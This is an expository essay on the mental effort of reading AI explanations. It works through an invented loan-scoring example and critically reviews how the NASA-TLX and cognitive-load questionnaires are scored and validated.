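# The mental workload of reading AI explanations

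## Why reading an AI explanation takes effort

An AI explanation is anything a user sees that accounts for an AI system's output, such as a list of influential factors, a highlighted region of an image, a similar past case, or a few sentences of written reasons. The reader usually has a decision to make, such as whether to grant a loan or order a scan, and designers hope the explanation will help the reader follow good advice and catch bad advice. But reading it takes time and attention. Educational psychologists describe this effort as cognitive load, the demand that material places on working memory. Human factors researchers, who study people operating aircraft and other machines, describe it as mental workload, roughly how far a task's demands draw on a person's limited mental capacity. Studies of AI explanations use both concepts, often without distinguishing them.

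### One loan, four outputs

Take an invented case. An applicant wants to borrow $12,000, and an AI scoring tool recommends that the bank turn her down. The tool starts every applicant at 62 points, adds or subtracts points for the entries in the file, and recommends approval at 55 or above. This applicant ends up with 48. The loan officer handling the file might see any of the following:

- The answer alone: "Decline."
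- The answer with weighted factors: "Decline. Starting score 62. Debt payments at 45% of income, −14. Two late payments in the past year, −9. Eight years with one employer, +6. Savings, +3. Total 48."
- The answer with a statement of what would have changed it, which researchers call a counterfactual explanation: "Decline. With debt payments at 37% of income, the recommendation would have been to approve."
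- The answer with written reasons: "Decline. The applicant already spends close to half her income on debt and paid late twice in the past year. Steady employment and some savings do not make up for that."

Designers can also explain a decision by pointing to a past applicant with similar debts who defaulted, or by stating a rule, such as turning down anyone with a late payment on file and debt payments above 40% of income. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) compares how well users understand the rule format and the weighted one.

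Whichever version the officer gets, she has up to three jobs. She has to decode the explanation by working out that −9 means nine points off a score and that everybody starts at 62. She has to connect it to the case by finding the late payments in the file and confirming that they are the ones the tool counted. And she has to check whether the reasons are true and whether they lead to the answer.

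These jobs come apart as soon as something is wrong. Suppose a note in the file records that the bank itself caused both late payments by mishandling a change of account number. With the weighted factors, the officer can cancel the nine points, get 57, and see that the recommendation ought to be approval. The written reasons are easier to read and do mention the late payments, but they give no sizes, so she can't tell whether the error matters. The counterfactual is shorter still and concerns only debt, which is no help at all here. With the bare answer she either assesses the file from scratch or goes along with the tool. So the version that takes the most decoding is the only one that supports the check. (Even that depends on the tool being a simple sum. In models where factors interact, taking one away changes what the others are worth, and her subtraction would only be an approximation.)

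### What working memory can hold

Cognitive load theory grew out of research on how students solve problems, and John Sweller published the first full description of it in 1988. It starts from the premise that new information has to pass through working memory, where people can process only a few items at a time, for a few seconds (Kalyuga, 2011, *Cognitive Load Theory*). This limit mostly doesn't apply to information that a person has already organised in long-term memory. *Cognitive Architecture and Instructional Design* (Sweller, van Merrienboer and Paas, 2019) gives the example of the word "characteristics", which a fluent reader takes in as one item and a beginner sees as a row of separate squiggles. The load of a text therefore depends on the reader's knowledge as well as on the text itself.

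Cognitive load theory sorts load by its source. Intrinsic load comes from the difficulty of the material itself. To see why the tool turned this applicant down, any reader has to relate the deductions to the total and the total to the pass mark. Extraneous load comes from how the material is presented, for instance as a list of factors full of unexplained codes. Germane load comes from building understanding, such as forming a general idea of how the tool treats people with heavy debts.

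Chen, Paas and Sweller (2023), in *A Cognitive Load Theory Approach to Defining and Measuring Task Complexity*, roughly measure a task's complexity by counting its interacting elements. An element is any concept or procedure a person has to process, and elements interact when they only make sense together. By their count, solving a/b = c for a involves 28 interacting elements for a beginner, but only one for someone who has the whole procedure in memory. The symbols of the periodic table are hard to learn because there are so many, but a student can learn them one at a time, so the load at any given moment stays low. Similarly, an AI explanation with twenty factors could be tedious without being very demanding if the reader can dismiss the factors one by one, while an explanation with five factors that only make sense together may be more demanding.

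Layout adds elements beyond those in the content. Chen and colleagues take a geometry problem with the diagram in one place and the solution steps in another, and count about eight elements, most of them from searching for the angles the steps refer to. Writing the steps onto the diagram reduces the count to two. Researchers call the extra load from separating diagram and steps in this way the split-attention effect. AI explanations seem prone to it, since the explanation often sits in one panel and the case it concerns in another.

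The same procedure works on the loan. Suppose the officer is new to the tool and wants to know whether the recommendation would still hold if she disregarded the late payments. In a split layout, the explanation uses short codes in its own panel, the application is in a second window, and the pass mark is in the lending manual. She needs ten elements: the code DLQ12 (1), its meaning from the key (2), the matching line in the application (3), the note about the bank's error (4), the nine-point deduction (5), the fact that cancelling a deduction raises the total (6), the current total of 48 (7), the pass mark of 55 (8), the new total of 57 (9), and the comparison of 57 with 55 (10). An integrated layout puts the points, in plain words, on the relevant line of the application, with the total and the pass mark at the foot. This removes the first three elements and leaves seven.

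The three elements that dropped out were all searching and matching, which is clearly extraneous load. The remaining seven are the check itself. The tally is crude, because it treats the pass mark as one element in both layouts, although in the split one the officer has to go and find it. Chen and colleagues call such counts estimates, because they depend on guessing what the reader already knows, and add that small differences in the count are unlikely to show up in an experiment. The difference between ten and seven is small, so a study comparing these two screens might well find no effect, and that would be only weak evidence against the theory.

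### Saying it twice, and saying it to an expert

Putting everything on one screen can also add effort if some of it repeats the rest. In 1991 Paul Chandler and John Sweller used a diagram of blood flow through the heart and lungs together with text describing the same flow, and found that learners did better with the diagram alone. Sweller and colleagues attribute this redundancy effect to the effort of processing both sources before discovering that they are identical. A bank that shows weighted factors followed by a paragraph restating them gives its officers the same extra work. With an AI tool, officers do have a reason to read both, because the paragraph and the numbers might disagree. *Cognitive load theory, educational research, and instructional design* (de Jong, 2009), a critical review of the theory, cites a 2008 experiment in which repeated information helped learners, as long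 as it was short and close to what it repeated.

Whether information is redundant depends on the reader. A glossary entry for DLQ12 helps the new officer but gets in the way of a colleague who has read that code every day for five years. This is the expertise-reversal effect, in which support that helps novices becomes less useful as their knowledge grows and can eventually do harm. Sweller and colleagues explain it by the number of separate elements a reader has to handle. The novice's ten elements have combined into two or three for the veteran, who gains nothing from the help but still has to process it. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) applies the idea to conversations with chatbots, where users have to simultaneously take in generated text, keep track of the exchange and work out what to ask next. That study uses cognitive load theory as an interpretive framework and doesn't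 measure load directly, so it can't establish how large the effect is with AI.

Classroom research rarely had to deal with readers who are expert in one part of a task and beginners in another. A loan officer with twenty years in lending may be a beginner at reading contribution scores, and the data scientist who built the tool may know nothing about lending. The expertise-reversal effect therefore predicts something only when "expert" and "novice" refer to a particular job (decoding, connecting or checking). Even knowing the format may not be enough. In interviews reported in *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025), one view was that explanations from current methods are "rather overwhelming" for people with experience and "rather incomprehensible" for people without it.

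### Workload as a share of capacity

The concept of mental workload comes from aviation research in the 1970s and 1980s, when researchers wanted to know how much a pilot could handle in an automated aircraft. They needed a theory of which mental resources are limited. *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?* (Babaei, Dingler and colleagues, 2025) traces the main theories. Daniel Kahneman proposed in 1973 that attention is a single limited pool, which a person can divide freely among tasks. Performance fails when the tasks together demand more than the pool holds. Christopher Wickens proposed several pools instead. In his account, tasks compete more when they share a stage of processing (perceiving and thinking, or selecting and carrying out an action), a code (spatial or verbal), a sense, or, within vision, a type of sight (sharp focal or peripheral). For example, a driver can listen to directions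 more easily than read them, because driving already requires watching the road.

The two models have different implications for how to present AI explanations. If there is one pool, then when the officer is on the telephone with the applicant and has the written reasons on her screen, only the combined demand of the call and the text matters. If there are several, the call and the text both need verbal resources, so a simple bar chart of the factors might distract her less than a paragraph of the same difficulty. Reading the explanation aloud to her would not work during a call, but might work well while she is looking through the file, provided it is brief. Sweller and colleagues report that combining speech with visual material works better than visual material alone for short passages but worse for long ones, because listeners have to remember words they can no longer hear.

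Researchers have never agreed on what workload is. A 2022 review that Babaei and colleagues cite found 68 definitions. Some define workload by the task, some by the person's effort, a few by performance, and the most widely cited ones by some interaction of these. Xie and Salvendy wrote in 2000 that "nobody seems to know what mental workload is". Here, workload means how far a task's demands draw on limited capacity, an idea that is common to many of these definitions and as vague as they are.

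Mental workload is different from cognitive load, though Babaei and colleagues complain that researchers in human-computer interaction use the terms interchangeably despite their different meanings and origins. Cognitive load theory is about learning, and whether material leaves people enough working memory to learn from it. Workload research is about performance on the job, and its measures also include things like time pressure and frustration. An officer with perfectly clear explanations and forty files to clear before noon has a high workload but a low cognitive load from each explanation. A trainee with a whole afternoon to puzzle over a dense list of factors is closer to the reverse. So if an explanation raises scores on the NASA-TLX, the standard workload questionnaire, that doesn't show that the explanation was badly laid out or that anyone learned less.

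Mental effort is different from both. De Jong uses dictionary definitions to separate load, which a person experiences, from effort, which a person exerts. Load can rise while effort falls. Faced with a long list of codes, the officer may give up and just glance at the word "Decline". Her low score on an effort scale would make the list look like an excellent explanation, even though it was demanding to read.

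### What to expect from an explanation

Whether an explanation lightens the officer's work depends on what she would have done without it. Its measured effect on workload therefore depends on the comparison condition, meaning whatever researchers compare the explanation with. Compared with no AI at all, the weighted factors might save her a lot of work, because they point to the entries that matter in a long file. Compared with the answer alone, they are more to read, unless she would otherwise have checked the file by hand. An explanation can save time for an officer who rechecks everything, but only adds reading for one who always accepts the tool's answer. (Whether people check at all may depend on how the effort of checking compares with the benefit.) The same screen could lower workload in one experiment and raise it in another without the results contradicting each other.

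Cognitive load theory also predicts that cutting extraneous load should not reduce understanding, and should improve it if the reader uses the freed capacity, whereas cutting germane load should reduce understanding. For example, if the bank adds the line "Without this entry: approve" next to the late payments in the seven-element integrated layout, the officer needs perhaps two elements, the note about the bank's error and the new recommendation. She gets the right decision faster, but she never does the sum and may not notice that debt counts for more than late payments, which she would want to know when the next odd case arrives.

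Simplifying AI explanations should lower workload whether the load is extraneous or germane. If most of it is extraneous, understanding should stay the same or improve, but if much of it is germane, understanding should fall too. Workload results alone therefore can't distinguish the two cases.

Some theorists therefore reject low load as a goal. Paas and van Merriënboer (2020), in *Cognitive-Load Theory*, describe the field's aim as replacing unproductive load with productive load. Yatani, Sramek and Yang (2024), in *AI as Extraherics*, go further and argue that AI tools should deliberately raise germane (productive) load by asking users questions or offering other perspectives where a tool would normally give an answer. This is a design proposal based on a survey of 50 prototypes, and how much extra load busy users will tolerate remains an open question. An older result from geometry teaching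 suggests there is a limit. Varied practice problems improved students' ability to apply what they had learned when they studied worked examples, which kept the rest of the load low. The benefit did not appear when students had to solve the problems themselves and were already under high load.

Early workload researchers worried about overload, where demands exceed a person's capacity and errors follow. Later researchers found that performance can also suffer from underload, when a task demands too little, so less work is not always better. Many in human-computer interaction now assume that performance follows an inverted U and is best at a moderate workload. An officer who sees "Approve" or "Decline" two hundred times a day and clicks to confirm may perform worse because of underload.

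The curve deserves less confidence than it usually gets. Babaei and colleagues point out that the causation runs both ways, since failing at a task makes it feel more demanding. People also adapt. They may keep performance up through extra effort, to their own detriment, or they may change their goal. This change of goal matters a great deal for AI explanations, because an overloaded officer can stop checking whether the tool is right and focus on clearing the queue. Her speed then looks healthy, and her rated workload may even drop. And if Wickens is right that people have separate mental resources, performance can collapse at a moderate overall load because two tasks need the same resource.

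### The trouble with germane load

The prediction that cutting germane load reduces understanding is useful only if people can recognise germane load, and critics doubt that anyone can. De Jong objects that researchers assign the label after the fact. They call a high reported load germane if students do well on a test and extraneous if they do badly. He sums up one standard definition as "what is good is good, what is bad is bad". He also cites a study of troubleshooting in which varied practice improved performance on new problems without raising rated load, which left no extra load for the concept of germane load to explain.

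Kalyuga, who writes from within the theory, argues that germane load in its traditional sense is indistinguishable from intrinsic load, because intrinsic load and learning both consist of making sense of the interacting elements. He notes that theorists added germane load in 1998 because some load is plainly necessary for learning, not to explain a finding that the theory couldn't already explain. Attempts to measure germane load also conflict. One team measured it with ratings of how difficult the learning was, while another used the same kind of rating to measure extraneous load. A third team asked separate questions about all three types of load and found that the answers rose and fell together, so the questions may all have measured the same thing.

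The theorists largely accepted this. In the version that Sweller and colleagues set out, total load consists only of intrinsic and extraneous load. "Germane" now refers to the working memory resources that a person devotes to intrinsic rather than extraneous load. Their empirical reason for the change was that total load fell in numerous studies when designers removed extraneous load. If germane load had simply replaced it, the total should have stayed the same. They also report promising results from a ten-item questionnaire designed to separate intrinsic from extraneous load. The revision has been slow to spread, and Yatani and colleagues still treated germane load as a third type in 2024.

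The revision makes the theory cleaner, but designers of AI explanations now have to decide which parts of an explanation are intrinsic, and that depends on the user's task. De Jong describes an experiment in which students whose lessons stressed the deeper structure of problems took longer, and did worse on problems of the kind they had practised, than students whose lessons stressed surface features. The researchers concluded that the deeper processing had been extraneous for those problems. Similarly, a general account of how an AI tool weighs debt is mostly extraneous for an officer who needs one correct decision on one file, but essential for her manager, who has to notice if the tool starts going wrong.

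De Jong's other concern, which the revision does not resolve, is that wasteful-looking presentation can prompt useful thinking. A graph and a formula with the same content are redundant, but translating between them helps people understand each one. Similarly, if a tidier screen saves the officer from matching factors to entries, she might not notice that an entry is wrong. Inspecting the layout cannot rule this out. The practical solution is to test directly what people understood instead of inferring the type of load from ratings.

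### Understanding, trust and reliance

Understanding, in the sense that researchers can test, is a user's ability to make correct predictions, detect errors or answer questions about the AI or the task. For example, a loan officer understands an AI tool to the extent that she can predict what it would recommend for an applicant with the same debts but no late payments, or notice that it has counted the bank's own error against a customer. This differs from the feeling of understanding, which is all that a question like "Was this explanation clear to you?" measures.

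The meta-analysis *The Relation Between Perceived Mental Effort, Monitoring Judgments, and Learning Outcomes* (2024) found that learners who perceive more mental effort judge that they have learned less. Learners who give lower judgments do tend to have lower results, so perceived effort is a somewhat useful cue, but it relates to results only indirectly. These findings come from learning tasks. If they carry over to AI explanations, designers should worry that a smooth paragraph of reasons will leave the officer feeling well informed partly because it was easy to read, and that the factor list will leave her less sure of herself even when it has taught her more.

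Trust is a user's stated attitude toward the AI, which researchers usually measure by questionnaire. Load can damage it. An interviewee in *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* described getting "30 plots slapped down", feeling "overwhelmed and angry at the AI", and not trusting it. This is one person's account, but it fits the study's warning that excessive transparency can harm trust and decision quality.

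Reliance means following the AI's advice, and overreliance means following it when it is wrong. This behaviour is distinct from trust, which is an attitude, though casual discussion often gives both the same name. In the loan example, an officer who thoroughly distrusts the tool may still click "Decline" because the queue is long and disagreeing means filling in a form. Another officer may trust the tool but override it in this one case after reading the note about the bank's error. A high rate of agreement with the AI is not by itself evidence of overreliance, since the bank wants officers to agree with good advice. Overreliance can show only in cases where the AI is wrong, so an experiment has to include such cases and report them separately from those where the AI is right.

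## How workload questionnaires are scored and how valid they are

Researchers mostly measure mental workload by asking people about it after a task, nearly always with a questionnaire called the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX). Babaei and colleagues counted 270 papers measuring mental workload that were published between 2011 and 2020 at CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction, and all but two used the NASA-TLX. Experiments on AI explanations frequently report its scores too, often as a single number out of 100.

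### Six ratings and fifteen choices

The NASA-TLX questionnaire, like the concept of workload, comes from aviation. Hart and Staveland, in *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)* (1988), define workload as the burden on a person of reaching a particular level of performance. They had people rate ten possible components of workload across 16 experiments, ranging from simple mental tasks to flight simulation, and settled on six scales. NASA dropped fatigue as irrelevant to workload and found that stress and frustration largely duplicated each other.

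Respondents mark each scale on a line with 20 intervals, which gives ratings from 0 to 100 in steps of five. Suppose the loan officer from the earlier example has just finished a batch of files with the weighted factors on her screen, and answers like this:

| Scale | What she rates | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | How much thinking, deciding, remembering and searching the task took | 70 | 5 | 350 |
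| Physical demand | How much pushing, pulling, turning and so on it took | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Temporal demand | How much time pressure she felt | 40 | 2 | 80 |
| Performance | How successful she thinks she was (0 is good, 100 is poor) | 30 | 3 | 90 |
| Effort | How hard she had to work to perform as she did | 60 | 4 | 240 |
| Frustration | How insecure, irritated or stressed she felt | 35 | 1 | 35 |
| Sum | | 240 | 15 | 795 |

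The weights come from a separate step. Six scales make 15 possible pairs, and for each pair the officer picks the one that contributed more to the workload of this task. A scale's weight is the number of times she picked it, so it can run from 0 to 5, and the six weights always add up to 15. The two ways of scoring the questionnaire are:

- Weighted score = sum of (rating × weight) / 15 = 795 / 15 = 53
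- Raw score = sum of ratings / 6 = 240 / 6 = 40

The raw score, or Raw TLX, leaves out the weights. The same ratings from one officer give 40 or 53 depending on the formula, so a score is hard to interpret unless the study reports which formula it used.

Hart and Staveland wanted weights because people differ in what they count as workload and tasks differ in what makes them hard. In an earlier version, people weighted the scales by their general idea of workload. That reduced the differences between people but hardly made the scores more sensitive to the task. The published version therefore has people weight the scales for the specific task, and NASA tells researchers to collect the weights only after people have had some experience of it. Hart herself later confused the procedure. *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later* (Hart, 2006) describes participants giving weights at the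 start of a study, according to their personal definition of workload, which is much closer to the earlier version.

Weighting probably doesn't matter much, because the weights don't seem to improve the score. Hart found 29 studies that compared the weighted and raw scores. Some found the raw score more sensitive, some less and some equally so, and she concluded that "you can take your pick". In a 1991 analysis cited by Babaei and colleagues, Nygren attributed the reduced variation between people to averaging several scales rather than to the weights. The arithmetic is also flawed, because anyone who chooses consistently ends up with the weights 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, however much or little the factors differ in importance. If reading the factor list caused nine tenths of the officer's workload, mental demand would still get only a third of the weight. Virtanen, Mansikka and colleagues add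 in *Weight watchers* that some problems with the method are hard to spot while people are assigning the weights.

The paired comparisons also annoy people. In *Investigating the Task Load of Investigating the Task Load in Visualization Studies*, Pahr and Di Bartolomeo (2025) ran an online survey on the workload of filling in the TLX itself. They found the full version slightly more demanding than a shortened one and attributed this to participants' frustration with the procedure, since it took only a little longer. Raw scoring is now the usual recommendation.

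### What the average hides

Raw scoring averages six ratings, so it shrinks a change in mental demand alone, which matters for anything people mainly read. Suppose a denser explanation raises officers' mental demand by 12 points on average, from 58 to 70, and changes nothing else. The raw score rises by 12 / 6, or 2 points. Even with the maximum weight of 5, the weighted score rises by only 4. A study of ordinary size could easily miss a difference of 2 points, and the researchers would then report that the explanation had no effect on workload.

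Physical demand is the most obviously irrelevant scale here, since reading a paragraph isn't physically taxing. Some researchers leave it out. In the example, omitting it changes the raw score from 40 to 235 / 5, or 47, although the officer's answers are the same. Hart accepts that fitting the scales to the situation can be an excellent strategy, but only if researchers validate the altered questionnaire before using it. Mansikka and Virtanen (2026), in *Streamlining NASA Task Load Index for Simulated Fighter Missions*, take that approach for pilots in simulators, where some of the scales may also be less relevant.

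The performance scale causes a different problem because it is reversed. Good performance gets a low number, on the grounds that it usually goes with low workload. An officer who thinks she did fairly well and marks 70 instead of the correct 30 adds almost 7 points to her raw score, more than three times the effect of the denser explanation.

One remedy is to analyse the six scales separately, but experts disagree about whether that is legitimate. Babaei and colleagues insist on using the total. Hart and Staveland chose the scales because they correlated with overall workload, so in their view no single scale measures workload, and the mental demand scale describes the task, not its effect on the person. However, in *The Mathematical Meaninglessness of the NASA Task Load Index*, Bolton, Biltekoff and Humphrey (2023) analysed what arithmetic the ratings can support, found both ways of combining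 them mathematically meaningless, and advised researchers to keep the six scales separate. Averaging gives ten extra points of frustration the same weight as ten extra points of mental demand, and it is hard to see what would justify that.

The second position seems more useful for AI explanations. However, testing six scales separately at the usual 5% threshold gives about a one in four chance of at least one false positive, if the scales are independent. Researchers should therefore name the scales they care about before they see the data. For a reading task, these would presumably be mental demand and effort, and perhaps temporal demand if the user is under time pressure from a queue.

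In practice the scales are far from independent. In Hart and Staveland's validation study, mental demand and effort correlated at .76, and effort and frustration at .69. Hart thinks this shows that they all measure some aspect of the same thing. The scales may also overlap because mental effort is generally unpleasant, as *The Unpleasantness of Thinking* (David, Vassena and Bijleveld, 2024) found in a meta-analysis of 170 studies. An explanation that makes people think harder may therefore raise their frustration ratings even if nothing is wrong with its design.

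### What counts as a high score

We can judge whether the officer's 40 is high or low only by comparing it with other scores. Babaei and colleagues cite two large reviews of such scores. Morten Hertzum collected values from 556 papers and found them spread symmetrically around a mean of 42. Rebecca Grier collected 1,173 scores from 237 papers, and these ranged from 6.21 to 88.5. The officer's score is ordinary by comparison, though both reviews found that typical values depend heavily on the kind of task.

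Scores also depend on the setting. *How Demanding Is Healthcare Work?* (Hertzum, 2021) reviewed 87 healthcare studies that reported raw ratings on all six scales. The mean was 42 in laboratory studies and 49 in real clinical work. Within real work, nurses averaged 63 and physicians 40. Hertzum warns against comparing laboratory scores directly with real-life ones, partly because people at work handle several tasks at once and their mistakes have consequences. The workload score clinicians give an AI explanation in a laboratory is therefore a poor predictor of the score they would give it on a ward.

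Very different kinds of work can also produce the same total. Physical demand averaged 41 in the real clinical settings but was only 5 for the loan officer. Her total of 40 comes almost entirely from the other five scales, which average 47. There is also no agreed "redline", a score above which workload is too high. In 2006 Hart thought the field was still a long way from having one that would work across tasks.

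Percentages are worse than useless here. A score of 80 looks a third higher than a score of 60, but that calculation needs a true zero, and workload doesn't have one. Grier found two samples of people who had nothing to do except wait, and they still scored 12.0 and 14.8. If idle waiting, at roughly 13, counted as the zero, the same two scores would lie 67 and 47 points above it, and the first would be 43% higher. Neither percentage is right, because both depend on where one decides to start counting. (For the same reason, 20°C is not a third warmer than 15°C.)

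The steps along the scale may not be equal either. Babaei and colleagues cite evidence from Estes (2015) that ratings follow workload along an S-shaped curve, so the same rise in workload changes the rating a lot in some parts of the scale and only a little in others. Hart and Staveland had already conceded that their numbers "may not have provided even interval data", meaning data with equal steps. Bolton and colleagues, however, find that the individual scales can usually be treated as having equal steps when researchers analyse groups, though they give only an order for a single person. Researchers can safely write that one explanation scored 20 points higher than another, but many papers report percentages. Hertzum, for example, describes the nurses' scores as 58% higher than the physicians'.

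### Questionnaires from cognitive load theory

The NASA-TLX was not designed to measure cognitive load, and Babaei and colleagues advise researchers who want to measure it to use a scale that was. The simplest is Fred Paas's 1992 scale, a single question on which people rate the mental effort they invested on nine points from "very, very low" to "very, very high". Answering takes seconds, so researchers can repeat the question after every explanation, and no irrelevant scales affect the score. But a single rating can't show what people put their effort into, and it falls when they stop trying.

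Other scales try to separate intrinsic, extraneous and germane load. Jimmie Leppink and colleagues published one in 2013 with ten statements that people rate from 0 to 10. Three statements are about the complexity of the topic, three about unclear instructions and explanations, and four about how much the activity improved the person's understanding. Melina Klepsch and colleagues developed two questionnaires in 2017. In one, respondents first learn the difference between the types of load and then rate each type. In the other, they rate several plainly worded statements without this lesson. Peter Gerjets and colleagues rewrote three TLX scales for studies in 2004 and 2006. The demands of the task stood for intrinsic load, the effort of understanding the content for germane load, and the effort of navigating the learning material for extraneous load.

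All of these would need rewording for an AI explanation, and the new wording would need testing. Answering them also requires knowing why something was hard. A loan officer struggling with the code DLQ12 may not be able to tell whether the difficulty comes from the screen or the lending rule behind it. Leppink's germane statements also measure only the feeling of understanding, so a fluent but misleading AI explanation could score very well on them.

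Learning researchers often combine effort with test results into one figure for mental efficiency, which Paas and Jeroen van Merriënboer introduced in 1993:

Efficiency = (standardised performance − standardised effort) / √2

To standardise a result, researchers subtract the mean of all participants and divide by the standard deviation. On a graph of standardised performance against standardised effort, the formula gives the distance from the diagonal where the two are equal, which is why it divides by √2. A positive value means people did better than their effort would suggest.

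Suppose two equal-sized groups of officers take a 20-point test on how the loan tool works. Across both groups, test scores have a mean of 14 and a standard deviation of 3, and effort ratings have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1.5. Officers who had the weighted factors score 15.5 and report an effort of 6.2. Their standardised values are 0.5 for performance and 0.8 for effort, so their efficiency is (0.5 − 0.8) / 1.41, or −0.21. Officers who had the written reasons score 12.5 and report an effort of 3.8, so their efficiency is (−0.5 + 0.8) / 1.41, or +0.21.

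The written reasons therefore score higher, even though the people who read them understood the tool less well. The formula gives one standard deviation of understanding the same weight as one standard deviation of effort, but a bank that cares about catching errors might not accept any loss of understanding in return for less effort. The values are also relative to whoever took part, so they can't be compared across experiments. They also depend on which effort is measured. Paas and van Merriënboer used the effort people reported during the test, whereas many later studies used the effort of the preceding lesson. For an AI explanation, the first corresponds to the effort of applying what one has learned and the second to the effort of reading. The formula is harmless as a summary as long as the study reports the understanding and effort scores beside it.

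### How researchers use the NASA-TLX

To see whether researchers follow the same scoring rules, Babaei and colleagues drew a random sample of 75 CHI papers that measured mental workload. They excluded one because it contained no details of its results.

The papers used 22 different terms for what the questionnaire measured. Many used some form of "workload", others used "task difficulty", "effort" or "cognitive load", and five used no term. Fourteen papers changed the scales, most often to seven points. This may be partly because NASA published a version of the questionnaire that wrongly describes the scales as having seven points. Five papers added their own scales, such as satisfaction or annoyance. Twenty compared the scales separately without calculating a total, six used only some of the six scales, and two used mental demand alone.

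Much of the basic information was also missing. Only 14 papers stated that they used the raw score and two that they used the weighted one; the rest did not specify. Only five mentioned whether people answered on paper or on a screen, although Hart and Staveland found that ratings on a computer averaged 7 points higher than ratings of the same tasks on paper. *Design Matters* (2025) adds that the visual design of the scales and the rounding of ratings vary between studies and may bias the results.

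Because the sample is small, Babaei and colleagues put the margin of error at plus or minus ten percentage points. They present the review as a list of problems and don't claim to know exactly how common each one is. The review also stops in 2020, before most research on explanations from language models. Still, the papers it covers come from the field's leading conference, and studies of AI explanations come out of the same community.

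### Testing whether the score follows the workload

A questionnaire may fail to measure anything even if researchers agree on it and report it perfectly, so Babaei and colleagues also ran an experiment comparing the Raw TLX with the Multiple Resources Questionnaire. This newer questionnaire builds on Wickens's theory and has 17 items, each covering a separate mental resource such as short-term memory or word recognition.

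Of the 100 people who were recruited online and completed the study, 98 provided usable data. The screen highlighted groups of letters one after another, and participants typed sentences by pressing the space bar when the right group lit up. Each highlight lasted one second for one set of participants and half a second for the other. Each person did the typing task twice at the same speed. Before each round they did an unrelated memory exercise, easy one time and hard the other, so that the researchers could check whether its difficulty affected the ratings of the typing.

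The faster version took 11.81 highlights per character on average, against 5.64 for the slower one, which satisfied the researchers that it was harder. The questionnaire scores did not reflect this. The mean Raw TLX was lower for the faster version, at 48 against 52, though the difference was well within chance. The mean on the other questionnaire was higher for the faster version, at 1.56 against 1.42 on a scale from 0 to 4, but that difference could also be chance. The two questionnaires correlated at only .23, which is very low for two measures of supposedly the same thing. Raw TLX correlated just as weakly with typing speed, at −.23.

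Other results were better. The six TLX scales were acceptably consistent with one another, with a Cronbach's alpha (a measure of internal consistency) of .74. The memory exercise made no difference to the ratings of the typing task, which averaged 49.9 after the easy exercise and 50.6 after the hard one. Babaei and colleagues point out that this could be just another sign that the ratings are insensitive. They also found so much overlap between the TLX scales that a shorter questionnaire might do as well, although their overlap figures are hard to reconcile with an alpha of .74, which implies fairly modest correlations between scales on average.

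The main result is weaker evidence against the questionnaire than it looks. Each highlight lasted half as long in the hard version, so twice as many highlights took about the same time. By the reported averages, a character took 5.6 seconds in the easy version and 5.9 in the hard one. People in the hard version missed the right moment more often but got another chance sooner, so it isn't obvious that they should have felt a much higher workload. Ratings also varied a lot between people, with standard deviations of 14 and 21. With roughly 50 people in each group, the experiment would often miss a true difference smaller than about ten points. The effects of AI explanations on the raw score could well be that small, which is a reason to distrust null results in this field regardless of whether the questionnaire is valid.

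More importantly, each participant saw only one speed. Hart and Staveland assumed that people judge a task's workload by comparing it with similar tasks they remember, and suggested first giving everyone a reference task or showing them examples of easy and hard tasks. Someone who has typed at only one speed, on a strange one-key keyboard, has little to compare it with.

Most of the evidence for the questionnaire comes from studies in which the same people rated several versions of a task. In Hart and Staveland's validation, six men repeatedly performed 13 different tasks. In one, a simulated control task, average workload ratings ranged from 47 to 73 as the researchers varied its speed and timing. When the researchers repeated another study four weeks later, the new ratings correlated with the old ones at .83. Both results are good, but they come from very few people. The HRI Scale Database's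 *NASA Task Load Index (TLX)* (2025), an expert review of the original 1986 documentation, found a test of validity but no reliability coefficient and no test of whether the six scales form one factor.

A much larger set of ratings comes from anaesthesia. Said, Gozdzik and colleagues (2020), in *Validation of the Raw National Aeronautics and Space Administration Task Load Index*, pooled 1,160 questionnaires from 128 doctors and nurses in four experiments. Participants either looked at patient monitors for a few seconds and then had to recall the patient's condition, or diagnosed clotting problems from test results. They used either conventional displays or new ones that show the readings as an animated figure or blood clot.

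The scores mostly matched the researchers' predictions. They rose when mental arithmetic distracted the participants, and fell when participants answered correctly or felt confident. Senior physicians scored about 8 points lower than residents. The new displays lowered the total by 14 points and every scale by at least 10. This is encouraging for research on AI explanations, which also compares ways of presenting information to someone who has to make a judgement.

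Some of the support is circular, though. One of the scales asks people how well they did, so the links between scores and both correct answers and confidence are partly built in. The distraction result doesn't have this problem and is the most convincing of the set. Said and colleagues took no physiological measurements, although they consider them necessary for a true validation. They also invented the new displays and were developing one of them with Philips.

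They had also dropped the physical demand scale, which makes one of their comparisons unreliable. Their conventional displays averaged 54.6 across the five remaining scales, which they found to fit Grier's average of 52 for monitoring tasks. If participants had also rated physical demand, and put it near zero, the average would have been about 46 with the same answers on the other scales.

The questionnaire seems able to detect large differences when the same people rate both versions, but may well miss moderate differences between groups. But having everyone try both versions can distort the ratings. Hart reports that ratings of a task can shift with whatever people did just before it, and that people adjust how they use the scale to fit the range of tasks they are given. An explanation may seem demanding because it followed a very easy one. Researchers can reduce the problem by varying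 the order and giving everyone the same practice examples.

### Reading a score taken after an explanation

A score taken after the task measures how demanding people found the whole task, including the explanation, so isolating the explanation's share requires a comparison condition. The score can also detect differences in effort that accuracy does not. For example, officers may decide equally well with two explanations but have to work much harder with one. Hart and Staveland note that people who consider their workload excessive may act overloaded even when the objective demands are low, for instance by dropping parts of the task or lowering their standards.

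The score can't show when the load occurred. Babaei and colleagues describe a framework by Xie and Salvendy that distinguishes the peak workload during a task from its average over time and its accumulated total. Suppose we could measure the officer's workload moment by moment. With the explanation, she spends 30 seconds at 80 while decoding it and 90 seconds at 20 while finishing the file. With the answer alone, she spends 60 seconds at 40. The explanation then has a higher peak (80 against 40) and a higher accumulated total (4,200 against 2,400), but a lower average (35 against 40). Nobody knows how much each of these influences a rating. A designer would need to know, because reducing the peak requires different changes to the screen than reducing the total.

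Workload ratings are also uncertain because they depend on memory. Hart and Staveland observe that people can later recall only what they happened to retain from each moment. After 20 files, an officer may mostly be rating the last few. NASA suggests replaying a recording of the task and having people rate each segment. In two simulator studies, ratings from such replays correlated highly with ratings given during the task. Researchers can also use a one-question scale at intervals. Both methods still rely on people's own reports, which sometimes disagree with other measures taken while they work.

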